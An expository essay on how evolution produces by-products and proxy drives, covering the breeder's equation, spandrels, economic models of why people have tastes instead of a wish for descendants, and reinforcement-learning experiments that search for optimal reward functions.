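The Price equation gives a helpful trait and its side effect the same covariance with fitness if the two always occur together. A related formula, the multivariate breeder's equation, separates direct selection on a trait from change that arrives through other traits:

change = *G*β.

β lists the direct selection on each trait, meaning how much relative fitness rises with one more unit of that trait while the others stay fixed. *G* is a table of the traits' variances and covariances, counting only inherited variation. Two traits usually covary in this way because some of the same genes affect both.

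Suppose a breeder keeps the heavier mice in each generation and pays no attention to their brains. Measure both traits in units that make their genetic variances 1, and let the covariance be 0.5. Direct selection is 0.2 on body size and 0 on brain size, so β = (0.2, 0). The changes in one generation are then:

body size: 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2

brain size: 0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0 = 0.1

If selection favors larger mice, and brains grow half a unit for every unit of body size, brains will grow even though no mouse leaves more young because of its brain. Gould and Lewontin report a similar effect in real mice. Using Douglas Falconer's breeding experiments, the biologist Russell Lande found that selection on body size alone also enlarged the brain, with a slope of 0.35. On the logarithmic scale biologists use for such comparisons, that means a 10% larger body comes with a roughly 3.4% larger brain.

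A side effect can spread even if it does some harm. If the energy brains use made direct selection on brain size −0.05, brain size would still rise by 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.05 per generation. It would fall only if direct selection were below −0.1.

Once the mice reach the best body size, however, direct selection on body size stops, and only selection against the larger brain remains. Selection then favours mice that combine the same body with a smaller brain, as long as such mice occur. If the covariance were 1 instead of 0.5, no such mice would occur, and the extra brain would stay for as long as the body did. So the more a by-product reduces fitness, the more tightly it must be linked to something useful to last a long time. The equation also depends on researchers having measured the right traits. If an unmeasured third trait caused the extra offspring, researchers using β would attribute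 its effect to whatever measured traits went along with it.

Human brain size may be a by-product of selection for something else. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) discuss a model in which fertility depends only on the number of ovarian follicles close to releasing an egg, and survival is the same for everyone. The model has no direct selection on brain size, yet simulated brains evolve to the adult sizes of six human species, including our own. They call the human brain a spandrel of selection for fertility. The model doesn't match all of the evolutionary history, since Neanderthal brains reach full size too early and the path to *Homo habilis*, an early human species, swings between 400 grams and almost a kilogram.

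It's also debatable whether "spandrel" is the right word for the larger brain in the model. A larger brain holds more skills, the skills bring in more energy, and the energy fuels growth, including the growth of follicles. Direct selection on the brain is zero because the calculation compares females with the same number of follicles, which excludes the brain's effect on follicle number. By Sober's causal definition, the model probably does include selection for a larger brain.

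### By-products in the mind

Some claims about by-products in the human mind are about whole capacities. In 1991 Gould named religion, reading, writing, the fine arts, commerce and war as side consequences of a large brain. He thought that among the things psychologists care about, such by-products were "a mountain to the adaptive molehill".

Empathy is another candidate. *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares, offers a guess about why people wince when somebody else drops a rock on a toe. Human ancestors needed to predict one another, to know who was a friend and who was about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor could use their own brain to simulate another person's, because the two were similar. The simulated feelings also affected the ancestor's own, which caused the wince. On this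 account, selection favoured the ability to predict others, and the wince came with it, as brain size came with body size in the mice.

Alternatively, the drive is an adaptation, but some of its effects are by-products because it also operates in situations that never occurred while it evolved. Buss and colleagues give the example of moths, whose way of steering towards light leads them into candle flames. Selection produced the steering, but candles had no effect on how many descendants ancestral moths left. Similarly, the human hand is an adaptation, but its use for gripping tennis racquets is a by-product.

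Kindness to strangers can be explained either way. If the wince is a leak from a prediction mechanism, empathy as a whole began as a by-product. But if parents who felt their children's pain raised more of them, and people who felt for their allies kept more allies, then selection favoured empathy directly, and only its extension to, say, an earthquake victim on another continent or a character in a film is a by-product. *Human Values Are Contingent* also includes part of this second version, since it describes feelings for friends, lovers and relatives blurring into general goodwill. Evidence for one version is not evidence for the other. A study showing that empathy helped parents raise children would count against the leak as a full explanation of empathy, but pity for film characters could still be a by-product.

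### What it takes to show that a trait is a by-product

Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists accepted stories about adaptation because they were plausible. Buss and colleagues argue that a story about a by-product is just as easy to make up, so it needs evidence too. They set out what researchers have to show to support each kind of claim.

| Claim | What researchers have to show | Example |
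|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | The trait solved a problem of survival or reproduction while it evolved, and its design suits that job too well for chance or side effects to explain | Taste for fatty food |
| Exaptation of an earlier adaptation | An original function, a different later one, and selection for the later one | Feathers in flight |
| Exaptation of a spandrel | Which adaptation had the side effect, and what function the side effect later acquired | Snails that brood their young in the hollow of the shell |
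| By-product with no function | Which adaptation it comes from, and why the two go together | Belly button |

The snail example is Gould's, and the others come from Buss and colleagues. The belly button easily meets their standard, because we know what an umbilical cord is for and why it leaves a scar.

A claim that a feature acquired a new use also has to specify who or what gave it that use. Selection adapted feathers for flight. Reading and writing are too recent for selection to have produced them, so people must have applied existing abilities to them, out of motives they already had. Buss and colleagues think Gould often failed to distinguish these cases and called things exaptations although nobody had shown that they added to fitness. In 1998, they judged that nothing on his list met the standards.

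The female orgasm is a better test than anything on that list, because researchers have proposed specific hypotheses both that it is an adaptation and that it is a by-product. One adaptive hypothesis is that orgasm helps to transport sperm. If so, women who have orgasms should conceive more often, but Buss and colleagues judged the evidence for this hypothesis weak. Another is that orgasm gives a woman information about a man's quality or his willingness to invest in her. Symons proposed in 1979 that it is a by-product, and Gould later agreed. In their hypothesis, the adaptation is male orgasm, and its link to female orgasm is the bodily design that the two sexes share.

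So the by-product claim has the right form, but to establish it, researchers would still have to rule out the functional hypotheses and trace how the development of the male capacity produces the female one. Alexander objected that Gould had argued from origin to lack of function, and the objection is partly fair. A shared origin explains why women have the organ at all, but selection could have given it a function since. The weak evidence for sperm transport makes a by-product more likely but doesn't establish it. Buss and colleagues also allow researchers whose functional hypothesis fails to try a different one. This is reasonable for a single trait, but it is also the habit that Gould and Lewontin criticized.

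It is harder to tell whether music is an adaptation or a by-product. To show that it's an adaptation, researchers would have to identify the problem it solved and find features of musical ability that suit that problem better than hearing and speech already would. If it's a by-product, it might come from an ear for tone of voice, which would have helped ancestors tell anger from affection. That might account for melody, but it's less clear why it would make people enjoy drumming. If ancestors spent long evenings singing when they could have been sleeping or mending tools, the taste for music must also have been closely tied to something useful, or selection would have weakened it. Calling music a by-product of a large brain is too vague to explain this, because a large brain would explain any human ability equally well.

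Buss and colleagues also argue from a list of thirty findings about people that researchers reached by thinking about adaptation. They could not find one that anyone had reached by thinking about exaptations or spandrels. This is a good reason for psychologists to begin with hypotheses about function. But it is weak evidence about how much of the mind is a by-product, since people who search for functions will mostly report functions.

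### Why hunger is not a spandrel

The argument about fitness needs only the claim about reach. In that argument, hunger is an adaptation, and only its pull towards food that no ancestor ever met is accidental. Even if music, religion and empathy are all adaptations, they could have spread because they served fitness in the past and still fail to serve it now. If all three are spandrels, then minds contain things selection never favoured, but that doesn't show that a drive can lose its connection to fitness, because a spandrel has no such connection of its own.

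Hunger and sexual desire directly affected who left descendants, so they are not spandrels, though people who explain the argument sometimes use that word for every human want that doesn't serve reproduction. In the terms of the breeder's equation, a drive that pursues a proxy is like body size in the mice, because direct selection on it was positive in the past, say 0.2, and may since have fallen to zero or below. Direct selection on a spandrel, as on brain size, was zero or slightly negative all along, and the trait rose anyway.

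Spandrels are harder to predict than proxies. A biologist who knew what our ancestors ate, but nothing about their brains, could have guessed that people would like sweet and fatty things, because those were the proxies that improved fitness. Predicting a spandrel requires knowing how the brain is built and which of its parts vary together. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the wince, nobody could have predicted it from the advantages of telling friends from enemies, since a creature might tell them apart by some other method and feel nothing. They conclude that we can't expect an AI to acquire kindness the same way, because it doesn't start with a humanlike brain to use as a template.

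A byproduct can also become a trait that selection favours. Suppose the wince at another person's pain began as a byproduct, and that people who visibly shared others' pain then found it easier to keep allies. Selection would have begun to favour the wince itself, making it an exaptation, and from then on it could lose its usefulness just as hunger can.

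## Why evolution gave us tastes and desires instead of a wish for descendants

In the fruit example, planners who wanted descendants did as well as people who liked sweet fruit only because the planners knew enough about food to climb the same trees. A planner who didn't know that fruit keeps people alive would have no reason to climb, but someone who liked sweet fruit would climb anyway.

Economists describe what people want with *utility*, a number for how much someone values an outcome, and assume that people choose whatever has the highest utility on average, given what they believe. Since evolution favours leaving descendants, one might expect utility to depend only on their number, with food, sex and rest valued only as means. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) ask why people value anything else. They argue that people are poor judges of how their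 actions affect reproduction, and that wanting some actions for their own sake partly makes up for this. For example, a random sexual encounter leads to a birth about 2% of the time, and the odds vary with the partner's age and health. Mutation and selection can change the strength of a sexual urge far more easily than they can produce a brain that contains those odds.

### One meal and two uncertain chances

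In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an individual makes a single decision, whether to accept or reject an option it comes across, such as a chance to eat. It then either succeeds, by living long enough to reproduce, or fails. The probability of success is *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects, and Δ is the true difference, *p* − *q*. Accepting is the right choice for reproduction whenever Δ is above zero.

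The individual can't see either probability and gets only a noisy signal of each. A jealous rival may be standing near the food, or a drought may make it dangerous to skip a meal. The individual converts both signals into estimated probabilities by the same rule, and δ is the difference between the two estimates. Having only one rule is the model's main restriction. If signs of rivals are reliable and signs of famine are not, a good statistician would discount the signs of famine, but this individual can't.

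Success is worth 1 to the individual and failure 0. Accepting is worth an extra *y*, whatever happens afterwards, so the individual accepts when *y* + δ > 0. An individual with *y* = 0 eats only as a means to reproduction, while one with a positive *y* has a taste for eating. Individuals inherit different values of *y*, and over the generations those with the most successful value come to dominate the population.

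Proposition 1 of the paper identifies that value. The best *y* satisfies

E{Δ | δ = −*y*} = 0,

where E is an average and the upright bar means "given that". An individual with taste *y* can't decide when it estimates that eating is worse than not eating by exactly *y*. The equation requires that on those occasions eating and not eating really are equally good on average. If eating were better, a slightly stronger taste would turn some of these close calls into meals and raise the success rate. If eating were worse, a slightly weaker taste would raise it. So *y* = 0 is best only if an individual that considers the two options equal is right on average. Its errors elsewhere don't matter, as long as a higher estimate doesn't go with a lower true value.

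One of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples puts numbers on this. Let *p* be anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, and let the individual see it exactly. Let *q* always be 1/3, but let the signal about it be pure noise, also anywhere between 0 and 1. The individual takes both signals at face value. Across all the occasions on which the signal about eating exceeds the signal about going without by *t*, the true *p* averages (1 + *t*)/2. Subtracting 1/3 gives

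E{Δ | δ = *t*} = 1/6 + *t*/2.

When the individual thinks the options are equal, *t* is 0 and eating is in fact better by 1/6. The expression reaches zero at *t* = −1/3, so the best taste is *y* = 1/3. With no taste, the individual succeeds 50% of the time, no better than eating at every opportunity without looking. With the best taste, it succeeds 52.5% of the time.

In this example, selection could not replace the taste with a better rule for reading signals. Without a taste, the individual eats whenever the signal about eating is the higher of the two, under any rule that turns higher signals into higher estimates. The best taste also depends on the situation. With the same signals but a different fixed *q*, it is 1 − 2*q*, which is 2/3 if going without food is very dangerous (*q* = 1/6), zero if *q* is 1/2, and negative, meaning an aversion to eating, if *q* is higher.

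Samuelson and Swinkels admit that a single rule for all signals is unrealistic, but they argue that any brain must still interpret its situation coarsely compared with the range of situations it meets, and that building in the missing facts would take too much information. People seem to have some inborn knowledge of basic grammar, a fairly complete description of which fits in a couple of dozen pages. A summary of what is now known about nutrition would take thousands, and they suspect it would still be a worse guide than people's tastes.

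### A taste makes up for a mistake

The best *y* depends on how wrong the individual is about eating, and only indirectly on how beneficial eating is. Someone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate taste for courtship, however useful courtship is.

The best taste depends on the error in close calls, which can differ from the average error. If the true difference averages *a* + *b*δ, with *a* and *b* both positive, the best taste is *a*/*b*. In the example above, *a* is 1/6 and *b* is 1/2, which again gives 1/3. The smaller *b* is, the worse the individual's own estimate is as a guide to the truth, and the stronger the best taste. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why nobody can go without blinking for long, or easily hold back a cough after swallowing the wrong way at a dinner party. People hardly ever have good information that blinking would be a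 bad idea.

They also use this approach to explain why many people fear snakes and few fear mushrooms. Suppose that crossing a snake-infested swamp kills a person one time in a thousand and otherwise does nothing, while eating a poisonous mushroom kills two times in a thousand and otherwise makes the person very sick. A mushroom is more dangerous than a crossing, but someone who wrongly believes the mushrooms are safe nearly always survives the first meal and learns to stop, while someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe gets no warning and has a 39% chance of dying within 500 crossings. A fear of snakes that reassurance can't remove therefore does more good than a similar fear of mushrooms.

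### What history supplies and what the individual can see

Rayo and Robson (2012) reach a similar result in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, but they start from a standard problem in economics, in which an employer has to motivate a worker who knows things the employer doesn't. The employer is "Nature", which knows whatever has stayed the same over evolutionary time, for instance that fatty food is a vital source of energy. The worker is the individual, who knows local facts, such as where the prey is today and how strong it looks. Nature "knows" the stable facts in the sense that individuals whose utility suited those facts left more descendants.

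Rayo and Robson consider several ways to combine the two sorts of knowledge. If people were born knowing the stable facts, they could simply want offspring and work out the rest. But nobody is born knowing that the match between her immune system and her mate's affects their children's health. Instead, mates with compatible immune systems seem to smell good. At the other extreme, people could inherit a fixed response to every possible situation and need no beliefs, but the list would be immense. Rayo and Robson think that, realistically, people inherit a utility function that reflects the stable facts and use what they can see around them to maximize it.

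Under some assumptions about how acts and circumstances combine, they prove that this can produce the best choice that anyone could make with both sorts of knowledge together. The utility that does it has a simple form:

*U* = *w* + α(*x*, *s*),

where *w* is offspring, *x* is the act, *s* stands for the stable facts, and α is a bonus or penalty for the act itself.

To see why the second term helps, suppose a forager has to decide how many days a month to gather food. The number of offspring falls short of the maximum by the square of the difference between the days worked and the right number of days. The evolutionary record suggests 10 days, the forager's own observations suggest 6, and the record is three times as precise. The best estimate from all the evidence is then ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 6 = 9 days. A forager who wanted only offspring, and had only their own observations, would work 6 days.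 Rayo and Robson's formula adds a penalty of 3 × (*x* − 10)², where *x* is the number of days worked and 3 is the relative precision of the record. The forager now minimises (*x* − 6)² + 3 × (*x* − 10)², and so works 9 days.

This forager believes they are giving up offspring for food. They think working 6 days would be best for their family, but they work 9 because they want the extra food. On average, they have more offspring than if they had acted on their belief, because the belief leaves out most of the evidence. Rayo and Robson note that the split into an offspring term and a food term isn't the only formula that would lead to these choices, since offspring also depend on the act. But they show that, coincidences aside, offspring alone is never the best utility when people lack some of the relevant facts.

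The extra term gets more weight the more precise the record is compared with what the individual can find out. Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a hike across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, where the main dangers are polar bears and rivers. Hikers worry more about the bears, although rivers are more dangerous overall because they are so much more common. There have always been few good reasons to approach a large animal with fangs, but there are many to cross a river, and whether to cross this one today depends on things that only the hiker can see. In a later version of the paper, Rayo and Robson (2013) state the general claim more boldly, saying that the strength of a preference depends on how ignorant the individual is of the thing's importance.

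### Too few births to learn from

Robson (2001) argues in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that people have too few children to learn what food does for them by noticing which habits lead to more children. A person can compare hundreds of meals in a year, but only a handful of births in a lifetime.

Robson and Robalino (2025) give a small example in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*. Option A leads to two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3. For option B, the probabilities are reversed. An individual that tries each option once, then commits to whichever did better and tosses a coin if they tie, ends up with B a third of the time. One that inherits a preference for A always chooses A. Excluding the trial births, the individual with the inherited preference averages 5/3 offspring and the experimenter 14/9. This difference of about 7% per generation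 is enough to halve the experimenters' numbers relative to the others in ten generations.

The inherited preference sums up the experience of a great many ancestors. Robson compares it to the scoring in a chess program such as Deep Blue. The program can't follow every line of play to the end, so it looks a few moves ahead and scores the resulting positions by which pieces are left and how they stand. Programmers could set the score for a bishop by using thousands of finished games to measure how much a bishop adds to the chance of winning. A hungry animal might value a full stomach for much the same reason. In a more technical paper of the same year, *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) shows that an individual with the right utility function can adapt quickly to unfamiliar gambles by a simple rule of thumb, without forming beliefs about probabilities.

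Even a person who cared only about descendants, and had plenty of data, would face a hard problem. In *An Evolutionary View of Family Conflict and Cooperation*, the economist Theodore Bergstrom (2003) gives the example of spacing births. A woman who got pregnant whenever she could would probably not raise the largest number of healthy children. To do better by calculation, she would have to know how the best interval depends on her surroundings, measure the relevant conditions, and work out the answer. She would also have to decide what to count, since fewer children may each have more children of their own. Bergstrom thinks that a liking for good food and rest, along with a wish for possessions and friends who can help in hard times, may get her closer to the best interval than any calculation. The planners in the fruit example therefore had a much easier task than real planners would have.

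### Better knowledge with an old taste

In both models, the right strength for a taste depends on what the individual fails to understand. In the example where the best *y* was 1/3, if the signal about going without food is now accurate half the time, but the individual can't tell when, the best *y* drops to 0.10. It drops to 0.02 if the signal is accurate nine times in ten, and to zero if it is always accurate. Samuelson and Swinkels find the same pattern in most of their examples. They also construct an exception, in which the best utility discourages an act that the individual has relatively good information about and leaves alone one that it has worse information about.

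However, an individual inherits its *y* and cannot reduce it by learning the facts. The success rates in the example show the resulting disadvantage.

| What the individual knows about going without food | Taste for eating | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | None | 50.0% |
| Nothing useful | 1/3 | 52.5% |
| The exact chance | 1/3 | 50.0% |
| The exact chance | None | 55.6% |

An individual that learns exactly how safe it is to skip a meal, but keeps its ancestors' taste for food, eats at every opportunity and does worse than they did. Its ancestors overestimated how safe it was to skip a meal, and their taste for food made up for this error. The individual no longer makes the error, so the same taste makes it eat too often.

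The forager would have the same problem. If told what the evolutionary record shows, they would revise their own estimate from 6 days to 9. The penalty for straying from 10 would still apply, so they would work 9¾ days, counting the record twice, once as a belief and once as a desire. By contrast, a forager who gets better at judging this month's conditions still benefits, though less than one whose tastes could adjust.

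Food and danger stay the same in both examples. In these models, a drive can diverge from fitness merely because the individual has learned something that the drive already accounted for. People usually attribute the gap between drives and fitness to changes in the environment, such as cheap sugar. It is hard to say how much learning has contributed to that gap in human history, because the knowledge and the supermarkets arrived at roughly the same time.

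In the models, people want food as well as offspring, so someone who learns that a second dessert does nothing for their reproduction has one less reason to eat it but still wants the food. Samuelson and Swinkels recommend treating a strong urge as evidence and asking how much weight it deserves, but this advice is for people who want to know what is good for them or their children. For example, a pregnant woman's craving may be a good reason to think that a food will benefit the baby.

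### Inner conflict as good design

People often feel torn about food or sex, but Samuelson and Swinkels deny that this shows that old drives don't fit modern life. Most of their paper is about conflicts in which the mere presence of an option makes people unhappy. For example, cashews are harder to resist in a bowl on the table than in the pantry, and some people would rather put them away than sit looking at them.

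Suppose our ancestors judged the risks of a hunt fairly well, because game and weather changed quickly and visibly, but were worse at judging whether they could safely skip a meal, since years of plenty didn't rule out a famine the next year. A taste for meat strong enough to make them eat what was at hand would then have sent them on hunts they rightly thought too dangerous, but a weaker taste would have let them pass up meat they should have eaten.

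A taste for meat can't by itself produce the best choices both when meat has to be hunted and when it's at hand, but a taste combined with discomfort at leaving visible food uneaten can. In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, going for the meat leads to success 9/16 of the time on average in both situations, and refusing it leads to success half the time. The chance of success from going for the meat varies more for hunting, so an individual that thinks a hunt is a bad idea is more likely to be right than one that thinks the same about meat at hand. The best push towards the meat is therefore 1/8 for hunting and 3/8 for meat at hand. A taste of 1/8 provides the push for hunting, and adding a penalty of 1/4 for refusing visible food brings the push for meat at hand to 3/8.

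Someone with this utility might avoid a steakhouse even if certain to order the salad, because the salad is less pleasant next to a grilling steak. Under the example's conditions, they also make better food choices than someone who never feels tempted. So temptation alone can't show that a drive no longer promotes fitness. Samuelson and Swinkels do accept that some urges are out of date, such as the wish to put on twenty pounds of fat before winter.

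### Drives came before understanding

The individuals in these models already estimate their chances of reproducing. Most animals presumably have no idea of reproduction, but they still have to eat. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the same online supplement by Yudkowsky and Soares as the essay on empathy, gives the example of squirrels. Food is plentiful for most of the year and scarce in winter. Ancestral squirrels with a slight urge to hide nuts were a little more likely to live until spring and mate, and over time the urge became a compulsion. A squirrel doesn't need to know about winter for this to work, and may not even know that hiding nuts now means having food later.

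A squirrel that hid nuts in order to leave descendants would need some idea of winter, hunger and mating, and of how they are connected. Such a squirrel might well store food more effectively, since a few studies cited in the essay suggest that squirrels fail to recover upwards of 70% of the nuts they hide, mostly because they seem to forget where they put them. But ancestral squirrels had to survive winters before any squirrel could have had such ideas. Beavers show the same lack of understanding when they plug holes at the sound of running water but ignore visible leaks that researchers have made silent.

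Human ancestors were in the squirrels' position for most of their history. A mutation that made sugar more pleasant had something to work on, because taste buds and a system of rewards already existed. A mutation for wanting descendants had no idea of descendants to attach the wanting to. By the time anyone could think about heredity, hunger and sexual desire had been running animals' lives for ages. Robson finds support for this order in the brain. The structures most involved in reward and feeding are evolutionarily old, while the frontal lobes, which people use for deliberate decisions, have grown a great deal more recently. He adds that it's hard to imagine reasoning evolving in a creature that had no preferences for the reasoning to serve. (The supplement draws a parallel with AI training, though an AI system may understand its trainers' aims much earlier in its development than any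 animal understood reproduction.)

Drives evolved before our ancestors knew where babies came from, but that doesn't fully explain why the drives stayed. Once some ancestors had that knowledge, a mutation could in principle have tied their wants to it. The mutation would have spread only if it led to better choices than the existing drives did, and where those drives worked well, there was little to gain. If it replaced hunger, its carriers would also have had to judge their nutritional needs correctly from then on.

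Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, used a simulation to test whether it matters if tastes start evolving before or after estimates of which acts produce offspring. Each simulated creature chooses between two acts. It inherits a taste for one of them, along with estimates of how likely each is to produce offspring, and passes these on with small mutations. In runs where the creatures initially underestimated how likely the act they had a taste for was to produce offspring, the average taste reached 0.84 when tastes evolved from the beginning and estimates only from step 150, but 0.40 when the order was reversed. Part of the difference arose because tastes that started late had less time to evolve. In runs where the estimates never evolved, starting the tastes late reduced the average only from 0.88 to 0.71, so order seems to have mattered as well.

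Korb and Brumley's simulation is a weaker test than it looks because it kept the true chances of each act fixed throughout a run. Samuelson and Swinkels had pointed out that this makes the problem trivial, since any strong enough taste for the better act leads to the right choice every time. Even an excessive taste for that act does no harm. The results suggest that an early taste can survive the later arrival of good estimates when it is harmless, but they don't show whether a taste that led creatures to make wrong choices would survive too.

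### Objections and replies

The models don't quite explain, as they were meant to, why we have tastes and desires instead of a wish for descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels's individual has a taste for eating but also values reproductive success, and they note that an individual that didn't would do worse. Rayo and Robson's forager likewise wants offspring as well as food. So the models show why a wish for descendants wouldn't have been enough, but they predict that people have that wish along with many others. Most people do want some children, which fits that prediction. But a couple who want two children and a good life for them don't seem to have any wish for as many descendants as possible, even one outweighed by their desire for food and comfort.

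Robson's own account does better here because utility in it depends on consumption, with no separate term for offspring. Rayo and Robson's formula comes close to this when the record is so much more precise than anything the individual can observe that the offspring term has practically no weight. The argument from order also helps, because it explains how animals could have had strong drives and no wish for descendants. None of these accounts shows how weak the wish for descendants should be in a species that understands where children come from.

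Korb and Brumley accept that tastes fill the gap between what individuals predict and what actually happens, but they accuse the economists of concluding that tastes are unrelated to how useful things are. That would be a bad inference, because if animals tend to underestimate both how good the good acts are and how bad the bad ones are, they will evolve to like the good ones and dislike the bad ones. But the accusation is unfair to Samuelson and Swinkels, who write that acts with a large expected value will tend to have a large utility. It applies better to Rayo and Robson's later statement that ignorance determines how strong a preference is.

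Korb and Brumley also object that Samuelson and Swinkels ignore memory and use individual rather than inclusive fitness. Neither objection seems to weaken the model much, because a signal in it can include anything the individual remembers, and "success" can include help to relatives without changing the mathematics.

A more serious worry is that all these models treat evolution as a designer. The economists work out the best utility and then assume that selection found it. Samuelson and Swinkels openly describe evolution as choosing *y*, and Rayo and Robson call their Nature a metaphor for a long process of trial and error that they don't model. The usual reply is that the process needs no foresight. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, if eating is the better choice in close calls, individuals who like food slightly more do slightly better, until the taste reaches its best value. Small mutations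 are enough because fitness has only one peak.

That reply works for the strength of a single taste in stable conditions, but it's less convincing for the mind as a whole. Ely (2011), in *Kludged*, models evolution as a series of patches, each of which compensates for a flaw in the basic design without removing it. As patches accumulate, behaviour can stay below the best level forever, even though the model allows arbitrarily large improvements to keep occurring. On Ely's account, a taste might be a patch on poor judgement that later makes better judgement less useful, much as the taste for eating did in the table above. This casts doubt on any claim that human drives were ever finely tuned to ancestral life. The case for proxies still holds, because it only requires drives that helped more than they hurt.

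The philosopher Jack Vromen, in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, makes a different complaint about Robson's work. Robson has early humans or their forebears facing a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers whose odds the player doesn't know. Vromen finds it hard to believe that they faced anything much like this, and objects that Robson offers no evidence that they did. For the sake of argument, he accepts Robson's assumption that selection ends up with whichever alternative performs best. He also defends Robson's use of economics to explain where preferences come from. It would be circular if Robson assumed that people already had preferences and chose by them, but he uses economics only to predict which kind of creature would win out.

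In *From fitness to utility*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny defends models like these in general terms. He argues that a model accurately describes an imaginary system, and that real people will always differ from it but need only resemble it in the respects on which the explanation depends. Vromen could accept this and still ask for evidence of the resemblance. That evidence is easy to find for some assumptions, such as that our ancestors had few children and ate many meals, but much harder to find for others, such as that they judged hunts better than they judged hunger. Researchers can't rerun human evolution in the Pleistocene with different drives, but they can give artificial creatures a measure of fitness and have a computer search for the wants that serve it best.

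## Computer experiments that search for the best reward for a given fitness measure

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, ran such a search with artificial creatures called agents. The agents use *reinforcement learning*, a method in which a program tries actions and gradually comes to prefer those that bring more reward. An agent's *reward function* is the rule that scores how good its situation is at each moment. Engineers usually write this rule by hand to describe a task. Singh and colleagues treated it as something an animal inherits, like the pleasantness of food, and had a computer test thousands of versions.

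### One search inside another

Each test covers a whole life. The computer places an agent with a particular reward function in a world drawn at random from some set. The agent knows nothing about that world at first and learns from its rewards until its life ends. The computer then scores the life by a separate fitness measure. After many lives it has an average score for that reward function, and it moves on to the next one. The *optimal reward* is the reward function *r* that maximises

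E[*F*(*h*) | *r*],

where *h* is everything that happened in a life, *F* is the fitness measure, and the average runs over the possible worlds and over chance events within them.

By this definition, the optimal reward depends on the agent as well as on the worlds, so a slow learner may need a different reward from a quick one. The candidates include a *fitness-based reward*, which is given exactly when fitness increases. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the optimal reward therefore can't do worse than the fitness-based one. The definition doesn't determine whether some other reward does better, or what that reward is given for.

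### Thirst, boxes and worms

In the hungry-thirsty world, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms with gaps between them. One corner has food and another has water, and these locations are fixed during each life but vary between lives. Fitness goes up by one for every step on which the agent isn't hungry, and eating stops hunger for one step. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent can't eat while thirsty, and after it drinks, it has a one-in-ten chance at each step of becoming thirsty again.

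Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which set a reward for every combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The best one gave −0.05 to an agent that was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to one that was only hungry, with large positive rewards for the rare steps just after a meal. A hungry agent therefore received 0.04 less per step when it was also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one also penalised thirst, and fitness peaked sharply at a penalty of 0.04. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst much more often, but those agents ate too little.

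The agent could in principle have learned the use of water by itself, because it estimates how good each action is in each situation. After each step, it adjusts the estimate towards the reward it just got plus the slightly discounted value of the best next action. The value of eating therefore spreads to earlier actions one step at a time. The water is at least five moves from the food, so an agent rewarded only for eating needs many meals before it rates drinking as worthwhile. With a penalty for thirst, drinking improves the agent's reward immediately, which is probably why the penalty helps.

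Part of the advantage comes from encouraging exploration and has less to do with food and water. A reward of one for a meal and zero otherwise did very badly, while a fitness-based reward that was also slightly negative for hunger did much better. Agents start with value estimates close to zero, so if everything they try is slightly negative, the things they haven't tried look better and they explore. Agents with a different learning rule might not need the negative reward to explore.

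The boxes world has the same grid with two boxes that hold food. When an agent opens a box, it has one step to eat before the food escapes, and an open box closes again with a one-in-ten chance per step. In one version, food appears only in the second half of a 20,000-step life, so the agent cannot gain any fitness during the first half. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.05 in most situations but only −0.01 when a box was half open. Because of this difference, agents spent the first 10,000 steps opening empty boxes, which psychologists would call play or curiosity. When food appeared, they already knew where the boxes were and how to open them, so they ate at close to full speed from the start. Agents with the best fitness-based reward had to learn this after the food arrived.

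The 2010 paper adds a harder test. An agent looks for worms in three dead-end corridors and can't see a worm until it reaches its location. Each time it eats one, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. This agent plans with a model of the world built from its own experience, but the model doesn't track where the agent has just been, so it keeps predicting worms where the agent found them before. Over 10,000 steps, agents with a fitness-based reward ate an average of 1.09 worms, agents that moved at random ate 60.5, and those with the best reward ate 408.7. The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on doing things the agent hadn't done recently as on eating.

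A reward for novelty made up for a defect in the agent's model. Singh and colleagues cite Samuelson and Swinkels, in whose model a taste for food similarly makes up for a mistake about the risk of skipping a meal. They accept that the advantage depends on the agent's limits. A simple fitness-based reward would be enough for an agent that lived long enough in a stable world and could learn the best behaviour. They also describe both sex and childhood play as "merely predictors" of reproductive success, though sex is more directly related to it.

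### Rewards that evolve through births and deaths

In those experiments a computer adds up fitness and picks the winner, which nothing does in nature. Kanagawa and Doya (2024) removed this step in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*. Their agents are discs that move around a walled space and eat. Food adds to an agent's energy, while moving and staying alive use it up. Agents with more energy are less likely to die and more likely to have a child. The child inherits its parent's reward function with random changes, but nothing that the parent learned.

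The reward function has two inherited weights, one for eating and one for physical effort, and both start near zero. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, the weight for eating was almost always positive in all five runs. The weight for effort was slightly negative in three runs, as expected when effort uses energy, but strongly positive in the other two. Kanagawa and Doya guess that a liking for movement helps newborns, who haven't yet found any food to learn from, but may hinder agents that already know how to forage. They suggest that rewards may need to change between childhood and adulthood. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a search for such changes.

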